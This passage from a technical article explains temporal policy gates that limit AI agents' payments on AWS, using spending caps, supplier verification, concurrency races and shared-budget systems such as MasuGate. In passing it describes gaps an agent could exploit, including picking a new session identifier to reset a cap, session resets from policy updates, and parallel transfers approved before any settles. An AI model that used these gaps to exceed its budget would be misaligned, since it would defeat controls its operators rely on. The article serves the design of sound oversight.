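The engine includes the current request when a condition refers to the same action, so the policy does not add the proposed payment separately. At event 6 the sum is $1,800 + $1,900 + $1,700 = $5,400, and the gate refuses the payment.

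R3 is a permission and R1 is a prohibition because, with two permissions, either one would be enough to allow a payment. If R1 were "allow payments while the total is at most $5,000", the agent could pay an unverified supplier while under the cap and a verified supplier after passing it.

AWS's own examples in *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* have this problem. They cover seven controls for a fictional private bank, and five of the policies are separate permissions for the same trading tool. If the bank loaded them together, a trade past the $60,000 cap could still go through if the agent had recently looked up a market price. The cap also adds up amounts from requests for market prices, not from trades. Another policy is meant to stop the agent from trading when its human adviser has been absent for 15 minutes, but as written it allows trading only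 in that case. Dogwood's grammar permits all of these policies, so a team would find the mistakes only by testing the policies on example runs.

### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several tool calls at the same time, so a cap on total requests can give different results from a cap on completed payments. In an AWS example described by InfoQ, an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three $2,000 transfers before any has settled. The table below shows both versions of the cap, then adds a fourth transfer of $500 after the others have settled. Each total includes the transfer under review.

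| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Verdict | Total of requested transfers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $2,000 | $2,000 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second, $2,000 | $2,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third, $2,000 | $2,000 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |
| Later, $500 | $6,500 | Refuse | $6,500 | Refuse |

With the first version, $6,000 leaves the account, because the history contains no completed transfers when the engine checks the second and third. AWS allows only one authorisation request at a time in each session, but this does not help, because the engine can approve all three transfers in turn while the first is still settling.

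The second version stops the third transfer, which keeps the agent within the cap. It also refuses the later $500 transfer, because the refused $2,000 request still counts towards the total even though the agent has spent only $4,000 of the $5,000 cap. AWS's pages differ on whether refused calls count, and if refused calls don't count, the $500 transfer goes through. Transfers that the gate approved but the bank rejected would cause the same problem, since the agent requested them too.

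A more exact total would count completed and pending transfers but not those that the gate refused or the bank rejected. After the third transfer it would be $4,000, so the $500 transfer would fit. The checker would have to match each request with its outcome and keep counting any transfer whose outcome remains unknown. The usage limits of Shivakumar and colleagues never reverse a count, which avoids this work but causes some needless refusals.

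Other rules share this weakness with totals. In the bank example, each approval by the adviser is supposed to cover one trade above $25,000, and the policy checks that no trade has completed since the approval. If the agent requests two $30,000 trades at once, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so both can use the same approval. AWS advises developers to wait for a tool's response before making a call that depends on it. A harness that makes payments one at a time would be slower but would avoid the problem, as long as only one agent is spending the money.

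### One session and one day

On AWS, Dogwood's history covers a single session. The calling program chooses the session's identifier and sends it with every request. A request without one fails if the company has a temporal policy. The gateway does not check that an identifier corresponds to a real unit of work, and a new identifier starts a new history. AWS therefore warns in its documentation that a limit on the number of calls applies to each session, not to everything a caller does.

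This suits R1 and R3, which apply to one run, if the harness gives each run one identifier and the agent cannot change it. An agent that could write its own requests to the gateway could pick a new identifier after spending $5,000 and start again from zero. AWS also combines the identifier with the user's identity, so two employees whose agents send the same identifier still have separate histories and totals.

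Policy changes can reset a total in the middle of a run. When a company adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends all active sessions under that set of policies, and the next request in each one fails. The harness then has to open a new session with an empty history. Suppose this happens after event 5, when the purchasing agent has spent $3,700. The agent can spend another $5,000 in the new session, for a total of $8,700 in one run. The reset also makes R3 stricter, because the new history doesn't contain the verifications of A and B, so the agent has to repeat them. A company that relies on R1 should let active runs finish or stop them before it changes its policies.

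AWS limits time windows to 24 hours. An agent that works for three days could spend $5,000 each day without breaking the policy above, although R1 is a limit for the whole run. For R3, the window forces the agent to verify a supplier again after a day, which is safer but may be unnecessary. AWS also allows at most 25 temporal policies in a set and three temporal operators in a policy.

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes a separate control that applies across sessions. It limits each user's requests, tokens and connection time across all the agents and tools behind a gateway. These limits cover periods of a second or a minute and do not track spending, so they can stop an agent stuck in a loop but cannot enforce a daily budget.

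At its release, Dogwood could not express liveness rules, such as R4's requirement that the agent eventually close every order. InfoQ lists liveness rules on the roadmap, along with windows that start at a fixed time of day and policies for groups of agents. AWS has since released a local engine for Dogwood, a sandbox called Strands Box and a policy service called Greenlight. Published accounts of these products do not indicate that liveness rules or spending caps across sessions have been added. Help Net Security reports that support for groups of agents is still to come in Greenlight.

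Strands Box widens what a total can include. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox that sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one event history. If an agent runs a script that pays ten suppliers over the network, the sandbox can check each payment separately, whereas a history of tool calls alone would record only that a script ran. One of AWS's examples caps a payments service at $100 a day. Files that the developer lets the agent open directly do not appear in the history, so a rule about reading customer data would miss them. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who worked on the design, acknowledges that the interpreters and other components add code, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy. The sandbox is a developer preview and so far runs only on recent Macs.

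### What temporal rules give up

Because each Cedar decision depends on one request, software can reason about all possible requests at once. Dogwood's temporal policies lose this benefit. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents open-source tools that use such reasoning to find policies that conflict, policies that have no effect, and sets of policies that refuse everything. In the bank example, such an analysis could show that one permission makes another irrelevant, without any test runs.

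These tools do not work on temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS created a separate language instead of adding the conditions to Cedar. Greenlight, which flags conflicting rules, can deploy policies to the AWS gateway, but Help Net Security does not specify whether its checks cover temporal rules. A company that uses temporal rules should assume it has to test them on recorded and invented runs. It can also keep as many rules as possible, such as the $2,000 limit, in plain Cedar, where the tools still work.

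Temporal rules also take more work to run safely. The engine has to store events, and evaluation can slow down as the history grows. AWS has published an interpreter for trying out the language, but does not recommend it for production. A company that wants to run its own version has to authenticate events, make sure their timestamps are reliable, store the history durably and keep customers' histories separate. The history contains sensitive data, so the company also has to decide when to delete it.

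There is little evidence so far about how well such rules work in practice. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) at the software company Redpanda tested a gate that is built around Cedar and also removes protected data from tool results. In 3,621 trials with four models, the gate reduced the rate of leaks and forbidden actions from 57.6% to 0.2% in the main comparison. The share of requests that agents completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because the gate withheld data needed for some requests. The researchers left rules about time and totals out of this test. They note that such rules need a trustworthy, ordered history, which a check on a single request does not.

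### Budgets that several agents share

If two agents spend from one budget in separate sessions, neither session's history contains the full total. The obvious solution is to keep the total in a shared database, look it up before each payment, and pass it to the policy engine with the request. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, show how this can fail. A team has a daily limit of 10 credits and has spent 9. One agent wants to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account and another wants to transfer 1 credit from Bob's. Both look up the total before either transfer goes through:

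| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 9, and 9 + 1 is within the limit | | 9 |
| 2 | | Reads 9, and 9 + 1 is within the limit | 9 |
| 3 | Transfers 1 credit | | 10 |
| 4 | | Transfers 1 credit | 11 |

Each decision was right for the total that the agent's gate read, but the second decision was out of date by the time the money moved. Peng and Wu call this stale authorisation. Ordinary database safeguards may not catch it, since the two transfers change different accounts and conflict only because both count towards the team's limit.

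Waiting for a person's approval makes the gap longer. If agent 1's transfer needs a manager's approval, agent 2 can spend the last credit while the manager is deciding. The approved transfer then no longer fits the budget.

Under Peng and Wu's correctness condition, policy-state serialisability, an outcome is correct only if the actions could have taken place one at a time, in some order, with each allowed by the state just before it. In the example, whichever transfer goes first brings the total to 10. The other would then make it 11, so a gate would refuse it. No order allows both transfers, so the outcome in the table is incorrect.

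Two simple designs meet this condition. The system could finish each action, from check to payment, before starting the next, but then unrelated teams would wait for each other, and one pending approval could hold up everyone. A developer could instead put the check and the payment into one database transaction, but that makes the rule part of the payment code, so changing the limit may mean rewriting that code.

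Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, keeps the rule separate. In slightly simplified notation, the team's limit is:

deny transfer when spent(team, 24h) + amount > limit(team)

The system that holds the money provides the values of "spent" and "limit". It also declares which parts of its records each action reads and changes. MasuGate uses these declarations to protect only the relevant records between the decision and the payment, so transfers by different teams can go ahead together, while two transfers by the same team affect each other. If an action is waiting for approval, MasuGate can either reserve the money or check the rule again when the answer arrives. In the example, MasuGate would refuse agent 1's transfer if it checked again, but would have refused agent 2's if it had reserved the money.

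A reservation would also solve the problem with the $500 transfer. The first two $2,000 transfers would reserve $4,000, and the system would refuse the third without reserving anything. If the bank then rejected one of the approved transfers, the system could release its $2,000.

Peng and Wu built a prototype on the PostgreSQL database and ran a scripted purchasing workflow with no language model. MasuGate allowed no policy violations, while Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and another system, Omnigent, allowed stale authorisations over shared budgets and stock. The latter two have their own budget features, but Peng and Wu note that whether their decisions stay valid depends on how a developer connects them to the system holding the money. The result applies only to the configurations tested. Because the workflow was scripted, the test shows that the failure can occur and that MasuGate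 prevents it, but not how often real agents would cause it.

The guarantee holds only if the declarations are correct. If the payment system leaves refunds or card fees out of "spent", MasuGate will enforce the limit on the wrong total. MasuGate must also control every payment from the budget. If an employee can spend the same money through the bank's website, the stored total has to include that spending before the next check.

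### Agents that each see part of the history

Some groups of agents have no central record. They run on different machines, perhaps at different companies, and learn about each other's actions only through messages. Causal Past Logic, proposed in May 2026, is a temporal logic for such agents. The idea of a causal past comes from Leslie Lamport's 1978 work on distributed systems. An event's causal past contains the agent's own earlier events, plus the causal past of each message the agent had received by then.

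Suppose one agent verifies suppliers and another pays them. The first verifies supplier B and sends the second a message. Once the message arrives, the verification is in the causal past of any payment the second agent then makes to B, so the paying agent's gate can confirm that R3 holds. Until then, the gate has no record of the verification, even if it happened a minute earlier by the clock. A gate that requires the verification to be in the causal past would refuse the payment in the meantime. It may refuse payments that R3 allows, but it never approves one that breaks R3, provided that the messages are genuine.

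To track the order of events, each agent can keep counts of the events it knows about, one for every agent in the group, and attach them to its messages. If the counts on a message show that the sender knew of the first agent's fifth event, and the verification was the first agent's third, the receiver can tell that the verification happened before the message was sent. This method, called vector clocks, works even if the machines' clocks disagree.

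R1 is harder because two agents might each pay $3,000 at the same moment, with neither payment in the other's causal past. Each agent's gate would then have a total of $3,000, although the group had spent $6,000. No rule that uses only the causal past can detect this before the money moves. The agents would have to ask a shared service before each payment, as in Peng and Wu's system, or the company could divide the budget in advance. With $2,500 each, the agents could never spend more than $5,000 together, and each gate would need only its own agent's history. But an agent with $600 left could not make a $900 payment, even if the other had spent nothing.
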